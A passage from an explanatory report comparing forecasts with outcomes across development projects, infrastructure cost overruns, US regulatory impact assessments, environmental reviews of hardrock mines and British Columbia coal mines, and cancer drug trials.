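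The gap later seemed to close, and by the mid-2000s the median return at completion had caught up with the median at appraisal. The World Bank's evaluators did not take this as proof of better forecasting, because staff were less likely to recalculate returns for poorly rated projects than for others, and this difference grew slightly after 1987. Of 1,299 projects that closed after 1990 and had a reported final return, only 24 had a negative one. The share of projects with an appraised return also fell, from 70% in 1970 to 25% in 2008. The Bank's managers objected that this decline understated recent practice, and counted a return in more than half of the projects approved between July 2007 and December 2009.

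Even the final returns typically include 25 to 30 years of benefits, and the Bank rarely checks whether these continue beyond the first 7 to 10 years. When its evaluators checked, they often found lower benefits than the appraisal had predicted.

### A benefit measured with a control group

None of these studies could observe what would have happened without the project. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) could estimate it much more reliably in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*. They studied a US government programme that insulates the homes of low-income households and replaces old furnaces for free. From about 30,000 Michigan households, they chose some at random and encouraged them to apply. They then estimated the savings caused by the work itself by comparing the energy use of the encouraged households with that of the rest, allowing for how many more of the encouraged households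 joined.

The programme chose improvements using an engineering model that predicted more than three times the savings households achieved. On the previous section's scale, that is a log ratio above +1.1, a larger error than the average for rail passenger forecasts. The work cost about twice the value of the energy it saved. Costs still exceeded benefits after adding the value of lower emissions, and the average annual return was about −7.8%.

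Households could have used the cheaper heat to keep their homes warmer, a real benefit that energy bills would not show. The researchers measured indoor temperatures and found no significant increase, so the model probably overestimated how much energy the improvements would save. This is the clearest evidence of an overpredicted benefit in public spending, but it concerns one programme in one state. It also applies most directly to households that joined because they were encouraged to, whose savings may differ from those of people who apply unprompted.

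### The dispute over cost overruns

The fiercest argument about the Flyvbjerg data concerns costs, and despite the insults it includes real disagreements about measurement. In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published a critique titled *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they divided explanations of overruns into two schools. "Evolutionists" attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope and definition between conception and completion, while "psycho-strategists" such as Flyvbjerg attribute them to deception and unjustified optimism. *Five Things You Should Know About Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) replied that the critics had mixed inconsistent baselines and removed outliers. Lavagnon Ika joined the critics for a rejoinder in 2019.

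Researchers disagree about which estimate to compare with the final cost. Many critics prefer the contract price, which builders and sponsors agree once the design is fairly complete. Flyvbjerg and Bester use the estimate at the decision to build, because a later one cannot have influenced that decision. That estimate is the right baseline for judging whether an appraisal misled the people who approved a project, while the contract price is more useful for judging construction management.

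But it can be hard to say when the decision was made. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed the projects in Sweden's national transport plans from 2010 to 2022. Estimated costs rose by an average of almost 60% between a project's first appearance in a plan and the point when it was ready to start. But for the 276 projects that Sweden finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs averaged 4% above the estimate at the government's final go-ahead, and the median difference was 1%. If benefits matched the forecast, a project with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 would have an actual ratio of 0.94 after a 60% overrun and 1.44 after a 4% overrun.

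Swedish forecasts are nearly unbiased when judged at the final go-ahead, which is formally the decision to build. Eliasson argues that the real decision comes much earlier, because the government almost never cancels a project once it has entered the plan. If so, the 60% is the better measure of how far the forecasts misled decision makers, and the accurate final estimate comes too late to be of much use. Eliasson holds a post at the Swedish Transport Administration, which produces the estimates, but this conclusion reflects poorly on the Swedish planning system.

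A minority of projects with huge cost increases also pulled up the Swedish averages. Half of the projects had increases of 20% or less before construction, and the most common change was close to zero. Early estimates therefore seem to be close to the most likely cost rather than the expected (mean) cost, so planners could produce this pattern without being optimistic about the typical project.

Researchers also disagree about how projects enter the sample. Flyvbjerg and Bester included every project with data they considered valid, and rejected about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data, often because the baseline or price level was unclear. They believe their results understate the problem because badly run projects are less likely to release figures. That is plausible, but notorious failures also attract auditors and researchers, which would make the results overstate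 the problem. Flyvbjerg and Bester also left out studies they considered statistically contaminated, so one side of the dispute helped determine the sample. Outsiders cannot easily test the effect of these choices because the database, which has since grown to more than 16,000 projects, is not freely available.

Eliasson's 2025 journal article largely avoids this problem by starting from a complete list of planned projects. But it covers only one country, and results elsewhere vary widely. Eliasson cites average overruns of 8% for Norwegian roads and 135% for roads funded by US development aid. A worldwide average will therefore depend heavily on which countries supplied the data.

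The disagreement about scope is harder to settle. If a city plans a two-lane road and builds four lanes, the critics would not call the extra cost a forecasting error, because it bought two more lanes. Flyvbjerg and Bester answer that planners know from experience that projects grow and should allow for it. Each position is reasonable for different cases. Two more lanes should carry more traffic, so an auditor who counts the extra cost must also count the extra benefit. But if a tunnel needs stronger walls because the rock was softer than expected, its users get nothing beyond the original design, and the whole increase in cost is an error.

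Flyvbjerg and Bester found that extra benefits rarely make up for extra costs, which suggests that useful additions cannot explain most overruns. This is not conclusive, because additions such as noise barriers or safer junctions may bring benefits that would not appear in a count of users. Better records could show how much of each overrun paid for additions, but Eliasson found that Swedish planning documents rarely state the cost of a change in scope.

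### Harm to people outside the project

Most of the harm in these data is money the sponsor spent. Construction budgets may include compensation for people who lose their land, but they leave out uncompensated losses, such as the smaller catch of a fishing village below a dam. The cost ratio of 1.96 for dams therefore does not show whether planners underpredicted the damage to rivers or the number of people who would have to move.

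Traffic counts give some indirect evidence about environmental effects. A road that carries more cars than forecast will usually produce more noise and exhaust than forecast, and a railway with half the expected passengers will probably take fewer cars off the road. The large errors in rail forecasts suggest that planners also overpredicted the environmental benefits of new lines. For roads, the average error was small, so forecasts of total traffic probably didn't bias predicted emissions much, though forecasts for individual roads could still be badly wrong.

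Ascher observes in *Coping with the disappointing rates of return on development projects* that lenders' initial appraisals often ignore the true costs of environmental impacts, even though economists can price some of the damage and could include it in rates of return. A review of World Bank appraisals from 2007 and 2008 for projects with commitments above $100 million found that only 13% clearly included environmental costs and benefits in the economic analysis. Another 34% quantified the effects without showing that they had included them, and 47% discussed environmental costs separately. If staff leave the same damage out of the rate of return at appraisal and at completion, the two figures can match however much damage the project does.

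## Do regulatory impact assessments err in the same direction?

Sponsors of public works usually underestimate the cost. Regulators have the opposite reputation, and many environmentalists argue that agencies make the pessimistic error of overestimating what their rules will cost. Follow-up studies only partly support this reputation, and they give more support to the claim that agencies overestimate benefits.

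### Unit cost and total cost

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later estimates for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25% of it, or within the forecast's own margin of error. All three were at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. The EPA paid for part of the work, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post at the agency.

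By this standard, regulators overestimated total costs for 12 of the 25 rules, got five about right, and underestimated two. The researchers could not classify the other six. These figures come from the detailed results, whereas the abstract gives six underestimates. The researchers published a larger version in 2000 with 28 rules, in which Simpson counted 15 overestimates and three underestimates.

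The total cost of a rule is the amount of pollution it removes multiplied by the cost of removing each unit, and either number can be wrong. Harrington and colleagues use a hypothetical rule that makes 100 plants cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 per plant. The forecast is $20 million for a cut of 7,500 units, or about $2,670 per unit. If half the plants ignore the rule, it costs $10 million and removes 3,750 units, so the forecasts of cost and benefit were both twice the outcome, but the forecast cost per unit was right. If every plant complies but was emitting only 50 units a day to begin with, the total cost is $20 million, as forecast, but emissions fall by only 2,500 units, at $8,000 per unit.

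The distinction matters a good deal for the 18 rules in the sample that came from US federal agencies:

| Forecast | Too high | Too low | About right | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Cost per unit | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The forecasts of cost per unit are not biased in either direction. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules removed less pollution than the agencies expected, so the agencies also overestimated the benefits.

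California and foreign governments issued the other seven rules and overestimated unit costs for six of them. Several of these rules used market incentives, such as tolls or pollution permits that firms can trade. Across the whole sample, regulators overestimated costs for seven of the eight market-based rules. Tradable permits reward firms for finding cheap ways to cut pollution, so one would expect costs under such rules to fall furthest below the forecast.

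### Benefits and costs together

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) checked the benefit and cost estimates for 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996. Agencies overestimated benefits for 19 rules, underestimated them for two and were accurate for 18. Twelve of the accurate forecasts were for pesticide bans, which achieve the predicted reduction by definition. Excluding these leaves six accurate forecasts. Later research found no benefit from three workplace safety rules, which covered logging, scaffolding and electric power generation.

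The cost forecasts were more balanced, with 16 too high, 12 too low and 12 accurate. The sample included six appliance efficiency standards, and costs were overestimated for four of them. Excluding all six leaves 12 overestimates and 12 underestimates.

When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required a third brake light on cars in 1983, it overestimated the benefit and underestimated the cost. The forecast benefit was eight times the later estimate, and the forecast cost was half the later estimate. The log ratios are therefore +2.08 for the benefit and −0.69 for the cost, which gives an optimism gap of 2.77. This means the forecast benefit-cost ratio was 16 times the later one. The Office of Management and Budget still considers the brake light very cost-effective, so the error probably did not lead to a bad decision.

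All eight NHTSA rules in the sample have comparisons for both benefits and costs.

| Rule | Benefit: forecast ÷ later estimate | Cost: forecast ÷ later estimate | Benefit-cost ratio: forecast ÷ later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third brake light | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Adding a passenger air bag | 4.1 | 0.71 | 5.5 |
| Driver's air bag | 2.5 | about 1 | 2.4 |
| Head restraints, light trucks | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
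| Weaker bumper standard | about 2 | about 2 | about 1 |
| Side-impact protection, light trucks | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Rear lap-shoulder belts | 0.91 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| Reflective tape, heavy trucks | 0.33 to 0.5 | about 1 | 0.33 to 0.5 |

If we treat the costs marked "about 1" as exactly right and set the tape's benefit midway through its range, the average log ratio is +0.52 for benefits and +0.07 for costs. The typical benefit forecast was therefore about 1.7 times the later estimate, the typical cost forecast was close to correct, and the typical benefit-cost ratio was about 1.6 times too high. Without the brake light, that last figure falls to about 1.1.

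The bumper rule saved money on bumpers but increased damage in minor collisions. NHTSA overestimated both effects by a factor of about two, so the ratio of savings to added damage stayed the same but the net benefit per car fell from $15 to $8.

Later case studies used better methods to estimate what would have happened without each rule, often by comparing regulated plants with similar unregulated ones. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarised nine of these studies, which included 34 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes. Agencies overestimated costs in ten comparisons and underestimated them in two. They overestimated benefits in ten, underestimated them in six and forecast them accurately in six. Morgenstern describes this as a slight tendency to overestimate both, but cautions that the cases are too few and too varied for statistical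 inference.

The evidence on costs is thinner than it appears from these counts, because nine of the ten overestimates come from two studies. One covered five appliance standards, and the other covered a federal loan fund for sewage treatment, which Morgenstern counts once for each of four states. The other cost comparisons are one overestimate and two underestimates. The appliance study also supplied five of the six underestimates of benefits. It did not separate the effect of the standards from unforeseen technical progress, so some of the appliances might have become cheaper and better without the standards.

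Without those two studies, agencies overestimated benefits in ten comparisons, underestimated them in one and were accurate in two. One comparison covered a Food and Drug Administration rule requiring egg farmers to take precautions against a type of *Salmonella* found almost exclusively in eggs. The study compared infections from this type with infections from other types common in poultry, and the results were consistent with the rule having no effect. In another comparison, pulp and paper mills cut their chloroform releases by almost exactly as much as the EPA had predicted, but cut volatile organic compounds by only about half as much as predicted.

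The largest cost error in this group was an underestimate. The EPA requires fuel suppliers to use a set amount of biofuel or buy credits from others who have used more. The price of these credits is an upper limit on the rule's effect on wholesale fuel prices. In 2013 and 2014, it rose to as much as 1,400% above the agency's cost estimate. Speculation probably explains part of the peak, but average prices were also well above the estimate.

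### Explanations for overestimated costs

The most popular explanation is innovation: agencies usually base their forecasts on existing technology, and firms then find cheaper ways to comply. When US officials considered a limit on a toxic chemical in beef, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers adapted and had to destroy only three. Forecasts for the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals did not include a substitute that nobody could produce commercially in 1986 but that was used in most new American car air conditioners from 1991.

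But expected innovations can also fail to arrive. The biofuel error arose partly because the EPA expected firms to soon make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste. Harrington and colleagues also point out that if technical progress regularly makes rules cheaper than expected, it is puzzling that it doesn't do the same for public works.

Another explanation is that agencies get most of their cost data, directly or indirectly, from the industries they regulate. These firms will complain if a forecast is too low but have little reason to correct one that is too high. Legal requirements may also raise estimates. Some laws encourage agencies to estimate a maximum cost, and an agency that has to prove in court that a rule is feasible will prefer to assume that firms will use conventional equipment rather than a cheaper method that might not work.

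Industry's forecasts seem to be less accurate than the government's, and critics sometimes confuse the two. When the US introduced a programme that let power plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, industry forecast costs of up to $1,500 per ton, but by 1999 permits were selling for about $150. The EPA had forecast a total cost of between $700 million and $1.5 billion a year for the first phase. Later studies put it at $700 million to $900 million in 1995 and 1996, which was within the agency's range, though towards the bottom of it.

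If innovation or industry data were the main reason agencies overestimated total costs, they should also have overestimated the cost per unit. For the federal rules in the 1999 study, agencies overestimated the cost per unit no more often than they underestimated it. The overestimates of total cost fit better with errors about quantity, which can happen when firms do not comply or when the agency is wrong about what would have happened without the rule. The sulphur dioxide forecasts, for example, left out about two million tons of reductions that would have happened without the programme, partly because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.

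Non-compliance can make a rule look cheaper than it would be if firms followed it. A 1970s rule required coke plants to install equipment to protect workers from fumes. Industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. The forecast can reasonably be classed as too high or too low. Harrington and colleagues compare it with what firms spent and treat it as an overestimate of total cost. The Office of Management and Budget classed it as an underestimate, because the equipment had turned out not to be feasible and full compliance would have cost more than forecast.

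In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) used 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules to look for causes of error in the agency's forecasts. Kopits and Wolverton are EPA economists. For ten of the rules, firms complied differently from how the EPA had forecast. The most common identified source of error was a wrong forecast of what would have happened without the rule (eight rules), followed by poor allowance for innovation (six). Errors often had more than one cause. For example, the EPA expected most car factories to meet a limit on paint fumes by installing costly equipment, but carmakers switched to cleaner paints, which some had been developing before the rule.

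The review could compare forecast and actual total costs for only three rules. The forecast was probably too high for two and about right for the third. For cost per unit, the forecast was probably too high in four cases and too low in two, but these judgments were often based on only some of the affected firms. Fraas and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the EPA's cost forecasts are generally too high or too low.

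The last explanation is chance combined with skewed costs, which Simpson's regression test could not rule out. This may be enough to explain the cost errors for federal rules, since they divide fairly evenly between overestimates and underestimates once the appliance standards are removed.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the errors in benefit forecasts. Of the 21 inaccurate benefit forecasts in the 2005 report, 19 were too high. If skewed outcomes gave each error a 59% chance of being an overestimate, 19 or more of the 21 would be too high only about 0.2% of the time. With an 80% chance, this would happen about 18% of the time, so very skewed benefits could still explain the result. Both figures assume independent cases chosen at random, which these were not.

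### How few rules anyone has checked

The Office of Management and Budget reviewed more than 1,100 major rules between 1980 and 2005, those with an expected economic effect above $100 million. Its 47 checked rules equal about 4% of that number, and some were not major. Fraas and colleagues report that only five of the 18 EPA rules had effects that large.

European samples are smaller still. Simpson describes a British study in which regulators overestimated the costs of five out of eight rules, and an EU study in which forecasts were at least double the later estimates for four out of five. Dutch forecasts for eight environmental rules were much closer, adding up to slightly over €12 billion, or 13% more than the later total.

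The American reviews also share much of their evidence. Harrington and colleagues had already covered 15 of the budget office's 47 rules, so the two reviews agree partly because they include the same rules. Researchers tend to study rules with good data, particularly those for power plants, which must report their emissions and operations in detail. Eleven of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed were about the sulphur dioxide programme.

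Researchers on Morgenstern's project tried to avoid this problem by examining entire classes of rules, such as all the limits on toxic air pollution under one section of the Clean Air Act, but they could not get the data. Agencies seldom plan a follow-up when they write a rule, and they have little incentive to pay for one that might embarrass them. Some of the experts whom Harrington and colleagues consulted believed that there was detailed evidence of large cost errors in particular rules, but the researchers could find no detailed follow-up for several of those rules.

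## How often do environmental reviews get the damage right?

An environmental review may contain dozens of predictions about noise, dust, traffic, wildlife and water, many without numbers, whereas a regulatory analysis usually has a few totals that an auditor can compare with outcomes. Auditors of environmental reviews have therefore often marked each prediction as accurate or inaccurate instead of dividing forecasts by outcomes. Reviewers do fairly well on this test, but they have done much worse when researchers picked one serious kind of damage and measured it.

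### Marking predictions one at a time

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions for 28 UK projects that had received planning permission. They visited the sites, interviewed people and read the project documents. They could check 488 of the predictions and judged 383 of these (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted.

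The auditors could not check the other 377 predictions, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the answer depended on timing. The share of all 865 predictions that were accurate or nearly accurate could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. The 79% applies to the whole set only if the unchecked predictions were as accurate as the checked ones, and they may well not be.

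Vague predictions can also raise the measured accuracy rate when auditors do include them. In a study published in 1987, an American researcher checked 239 forecasts from a representative set of 29 US impact statements. Relatively few forecasts were plainly wrong, and even fewer impacts had gone unforeseen. But only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was so vague. A forecast that a quarry "may cause some increase in dust", for example, fits both a 5% increase and a 500% increase. An auditor who accepts such forecasts as accurate would report an accuracy rate of nearly 60% instead of 30%.

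None of these counts separates damage that was worse than forecast from damage that was milder. Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian impact statements does, for numerical predictions. Those predictions were 44% accurate on average, with averages of 33% where the damage was worse than forecast and 53% where it was as forecast or milder. These figures imply that slightly less than half of the predictions underestimated the damage, but those that did seem to have missed by more. Part of this difference is automatic, because forecasts that were exactly right are included in the second group.

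EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, also considers the results of the follow-up studies mixed. In its view, reviews often overpredict or underpredict impacts but rarely miss one completely.

### Water pollution from metal mines

*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) focused on one serious harm, water pollution from mines that produce metals such as gold, silver and copper. When miners break up rock that contains sulphides, air and water can react with it to form acid, which dissolves toxic metals and carries them into streams and groundwater. Kuipers is a mining engineer and Maest is a geochemist. Earthworks, a US group that campaigns against destructive mining, made the publication possible, with support from the Wilburforce Foundation.

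The researchers identified 183 major mines that had operated in the United States since 1975, of which 137 were subject to federal environmental review. No single archive held the reviews, and the researchers spent about 16 months collecting 104 documents covering 71 mines. They then chose 25 of those mines for which they could get water quality measurements taken after mining began.

The reviews forecast both the "potential" damage if the company does nothing to prevent it and the damage remaining after mitigation, which means measures to reduce it, such as a waterproof liner under the waste. Nearly all the reviews forecast that water would meet the relevant standards after mitigation. Kuipers and colleagues point out that regulators could not have approved most of the mines otherwise.

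At 19 of the 25 mines, mining pushed contaminants above the standards in surface water, groundwater or both.

| Where mining broke water standards | Mines | Reviewers forecast low impact without mitigation | Reviewers forecast low impact with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface water | 15 of 25 | 4 of the 15 | 11 of the 15 |
| Groundwater | 13 of 25 | 2 of the 13 | 10 of the 13 |

Nine mines developed acid drainage, and for eight of them reviewers had underestimated the risk or ignored it.

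Kuipers and colleagues conclude that forecasts were more accurate before reviewers allowed for mitigation. The last two columns of the table are not enough to prove this, because they cover only mines that polluted the water, where any more pessimistic forecast would look more accurate. A full comparison would also count false alarms at the clean mines, but there could not have been many because so few mines were clean. Someone who ignored all the promised mitigation and predicted that every mine would break the standards would have been right about 19 of the 25.

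The sample may exaggerate how common the problem is, because the researchers needed water data and mines with pollution problems tend to have more of it. They did deliberately include some mines without notable problems. Even if all 46 of the other mines whose reviews they collected met water standards, mining would still have broken standards at 27% of the 71, far more than one would expect from reviews that almost always forecast acceptable water.

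Earthworks' *Predicting Water Quality Problems at Hardrock Mines*, a summary for general readers, describes problems as worse than predicted at "the vast majority of mines". This fairly describes the 25 mines studied, but the study cannot support the same claim about American mines in general.

The count also doesn't measure how bad the pollution was. A mine that slightly exceeded the limit for sulphate counts the same as one that released large amounts of arsenic. Toxic heavy metals were a problem at 12 of the 19 mines, arsenic and sulphate at 11 each, and cyanide at 10. Most of these cases have no forecast concentration to compare with the measured one, so nobody can calculate a log ratio for them.

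Some of the contamination might have been there before the mines. Kuipers and colleagues left out two mines for this reason. At a third, Royal Mountain King in California, the company blamed naturally salty groundwater, but state regulators showed from the water's chemistry that mining had changed it over time. Laboratory tests of that mine's waste rock correctly predicted problems with arsenic and selenium, but they also wrongly predicted problems with chromium and nickel and missed those with nitrate, sulphate and chloride.

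### From a promised liner to a polluted creek

At the Grouse Creek gold mine in Idaho, a forecast of no damage proved wrong within a year or so of the start of mining. The US Forest Service led the environmental reviews. In 1984, its reviewers noted that acidic water was already draining from an old mine tunnel on the site. They still forecast little acid from the new mine, because they believed the ore contained very little sulphide and tests of weathered samples had found no change in acidity.

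The Forest Service reviewed the mine again in 1992, before it expanded. New tests pointed to moderate acid drainage. Cyanide was also a risk, because the mine would use it to extract gold and it would remain in the tailings, the wet, finely ground waste. The reviewers recognised that cyanide could leak into the groundwater, but called the chance of a harmful amount "very minimal". The plan included a composite liner under the tailings, drains to collect anything that leaked through, and a system to capture and treat contaminated groundwater. With these measures, the reviewers forecast no impact on water quality.

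The Hecla Mining Company started mining in 1994, and in 1995 its monitoring detected cyanide in groundwater and surface water. The liner had failed to contain the waste, and the drains had not caught all of the leakage. Contaminated water was moving under the tailings, and cyanide sometimes appeared in nearby Jordan Creek.

The mine closed in 1997, and in 2000 it became a Superfund site, the US term for polluted land that needs a government-supervised clean-up. Monitoring last detected cyanide in Jordan Creek in June 2000. From 2001, the water entering the larger Yankee Fork had no detectable amounts of the contaminants of concern, but some groundwater remained contaminated.

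A liner also failed to contain tailings at the Mineral Hill gold mine in Montana. The reviewers had expected no impact, but contaminated water flowed out sideways and polluted groundwater and surface water. They had also expected the underground tunnels to produce little water, but about 15 gallons a minute flowed out, with arsenic above the permitted level. A later plan for the site included 100 years of monitoring and maintenance.

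### Why the audits disagree

Auditors could score the 1992 review of Grouse Creek very differently. The reviewers named cyanide as a hazard and wrote that it might reach groundwater, so a lenient auditor could count the leak as an impact they had identified. Another might argue that a single leak does not disprove a small probability. Kuipers and colleagues assessed the final forecast, which assumed mitigation would work and predicted no impact, and judged it wrong. Their standard is the most useful for judging approvals because regulators relied on that forecast.

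Reviewers are good at listing what could go wrong, and a long list covers most possibilities, which may explain why auditors find so few unpredicted impacts. Reviewers are less reliable at judging how much damage will remain after the developer has tried to prevent it.

Some predictions are also much easier than others. *A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component* (Read, 1994) examines the wildlife section of the impact statement for Olympic Dam, a large Australian mine. After ten years of monitoring, over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species recorded there were ones the statement had listed as confirmed or predicted. The statement was less accurate for mammals. But a correct list of the species near a mine doesn't show how many animals the mine will harm. A reviewer could also do well on this measure by listing every species in the region, since it has no penalty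 for species that never appear.

Checking whether living things have been harmed is harder than checking whether they are present. According to *Environmental impact assessment* (1991), scientists usually had to predict a development's effects on aquatic life without later testing whether their predictions were right.

An average over all predictions gives equal weight to trivial and serious errors. If a review makes 19 correct predictions about matters such as parking and construction noise and one wrong prediction about the town's drinking water, it scores 95%. So the British and American audits of individual predictions could both be correct even if reviewers usually underestimate the worst damage. The mine study is better evidence about that damage, but it covers only one industry, where pollution is unusually hard to contain.

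The audits also stop at different times. Kuipers and colleagues describe the successful forecasts as correct "thus far", because acid can take many years to appear. At the Thompson Creek molybdenum mine in Idaho, reviewers in 1980 expected the rock to neutralise any acid for 20 years. Mining began in 1983, and signs of acid drainage were visible by 1988. An audit in 1987 would probably have found the forecast accurate. At Montana's Golden Sunlight gold mine, a 1998 model put the most serious contamination from waste rock about 600 years away in the worst case and up to 5,000 years in the best, too far off for any audit to check now.

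### Confidence in mitigation

*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined how reviewers reached their conclusions about damage in 68 impact statements from British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. The study did not measure outcomes, so it cannot show how often the forecasts were wrong.

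In about a fifth of the statements, reviewers rated the significance of impacts before and after mitigation. They listed 447 significant impacts for which the developer proposed mitigation, and judged that 425 of them (95%) would no longer be significant afterwards. Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both how well the mitigation would work and how uncertain that was. In a typical statement, between 5% and 11% of the measures were worded in ways, such as "where feasible", that left it unclear whether the developer would carry them out.

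This confidence is hard to reconcile with the American mines, where mitigation failed at 16 of 25. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because a mine depends on many measures and Kuipers and colleagues counted a mine as a failure if any important measure failed. Suppose a mine needs 20 independent measures, each with a 95% chance of working. At least one would fail at 64% of such mines, which happens to match 16 out of 25. Reviewers could therefore be right to trust each measure and still be badly wrong to forecast no damage from the mine as a whole.

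In all 68 statements, reviewers relied on professional judgement to decide whether most or all of the impacts were significant. Some used numerical thresholds for a few impacts, but often didn't explain why they chose them. In 69% of the statements, they did not clearly describe how they defined significance. Without a stated threshold, an auditor cannot test these judgements, even if they are sound.

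The typical statement listed only two significant impacts from the project itself. Singh and colleagues offer two explanations: the review process may discourage the most harmful projects before anyone writes a statement, or the methods may be biased against finding significant harm. Their data cannot distinguish between the two, but their evidence on mines suggests that reviewers look for harm over too short a period. Acid drainage can continue for decades or centuries, yet of nine mining projects with a risk of it, eight had statements that covered only the short term, mostly no more than four years after closure.

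An agency's confidence in mitigation can also affect how thoroughly it studies a project. In 1990, officials wrote a short assessment for an expansion of the Golden Sunlight mine. They recognised a high potential for acid drainage and the need for extensive water treatment, but found no significant impact. Citizens sued, which led to the full environmental impact statement of 1998. Kuipers and colleagues recommend that agencies choose between a short and a full review based on the damage expected *without* mitigation.

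Since 2025, sponsors of US projects have been able to pay for a deadline on their environmental review, which could make some forecasts harder to check. Kuipers and colleagues found that some past errors arose because nobody had completed long-term tests of the rock before mining began. Sponsors can still run these tests before the review period starts, but if they don't, reviewers may have to make a general statement instead of a forecast based on measurements. Later auditors would have less to compare with the outcome.

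### Promised jobs and taxes

In British Columbia, environmental reviews also include forecasts of economic benefits, which officials weigh against the damage. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared these forecasts with outcomes for three coal mines in the habitat of endangered caribou. The mines provided 59% of the forecast employment and 34% of the forecast corporate tax, so the forecasts greatly overpredicted both benefits (log ratios of +0.53 for jobs and +1.08 for tax).

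According to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*, the Mining Association of British Columbia called the information "outdated" and said it misrepresented mines and their economic effects. The audit covered 1999 to 2019, so it may be a poor guide to newer mines, but its age does not make the forecasts officials relied on any more accurate.

A broader audit, *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), covers 27 mines of various kinds that won approval in British Columbia and were due to open by 2022. Thirteen never operated. The audit counts their benefits as zero, which is the main reason production averaged 77% below forecast and employment 88% below in the detailed results (82% in the abstract). Companies most often blamed delays on commodity prices and other economic conditions.

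Production also fell short at the mines that did operate, averaging about half of the forecast at the 11 with enough data, although three of them came within about 6% of it. The employment figures are much less certain because only four operating mines had enough data.

| Mine | Forecast jobs | Actual jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Creek | 110 | 21 | −81% |
| Red Chris | 293 | 240 | −18% |
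| Swamp Point | 50 | 0 | −100% |
| Mt. Milligan | 400 | 443 | +11% |
| Total | 853 | 704 | −17% |

The four mines' percentage differences average −47%, but together the mines provided only 17% fewer jobs than forecast, because the two small mines fell far short while the two large ones came much closer. The Brucejack gold mine, the only operating mine with enough tax data, paid 7% of the forecast amount.

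Including the mines that never opened makes sense for a government that was counting on their taxes. But a mine that never opens also causes much less damage than forecast, even if unfinished construction disturbs some land. An auditor who counts the missing benefits of these mines should also count the avoided harm, or the assessments will look more optimistic than they were.

The audit also leaves out any output or jobs a mine provided after its forecast closing date. Willow Creek was forecast to close in 2013, but it opened seven years late and was still operating in 2024. This approach fairly tests whether benefits arrived on time, but it understates what some mines will provide over their whole lives.

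Better data would settle some of these questions, but companies in British Columbia do not have to report how many people work at each mine. The audit had enough data for only 55 of the 81 comparisons it needed on production, jobs and tax. Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey (2025) write in *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* that no government agency or ministry systematically checks how much of the promised benefit arrives.

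There is less evidence about the harm from the same mines. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, concludes in a report that the economic benefits of coal projects in the region were overstated and that pledges to protect vulnerable wildlife went unmet. If so, the approvals relied on forecasts of too much benefit and too little harm. But an unmet pledge doesn't show how far a forecast was off. To calculate an optimism gap for these mines, an auditor would need a forecast of how many caribou would be lost because of the mines and an estimate of how many would have survived without them.

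## Do drug trials overstate benefits and miss harms?

Nobody could observe how many caribou would have survived without British Columbia's coal mines. Most large drug trials can show roughly what would have happened without the drug, because they assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison group. But a regulator who approves a drug still has to assume that results from a few hundred or a few thousand selected patients will hold for everyone who takes it later. This assumption is much safer for common benefits than for rare harms.

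### Planned and observed effects

Before a trial starts, researchers choose the size of effect it should be able to detect, which determines how many patients they need. In cancer trials they usually express the effect as a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which patients on the new treatment die or get worse divided by the rate in the comparison group. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means the rate is 25% lower with the new treatment, and 1 means there is no difference.

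The review *‘Optimism bias’ in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials* covers 130 publicly funded US cancer trials published from 2007 to 2017. The new treatment did significantly better in only 28 of them, and only 9.8% of trials had an effect as large as the researchers had planned for. The observed hazard ratio was typically 1.32 times the planned one in trials without a significant effect and 1.07 times in trials with one. A planned hazard ratio of 0.75 would therefore become 0.99, or almost no effect, in the first group and 0.80 in the second.

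An earlier review of US trials published between 1955 and 2006 found larger multiples, 1.34 and 1.86. The comparison is rough because that review grouped trials by whether their results were conclusive. However, more of the older trials (17%) reached the planned effect.

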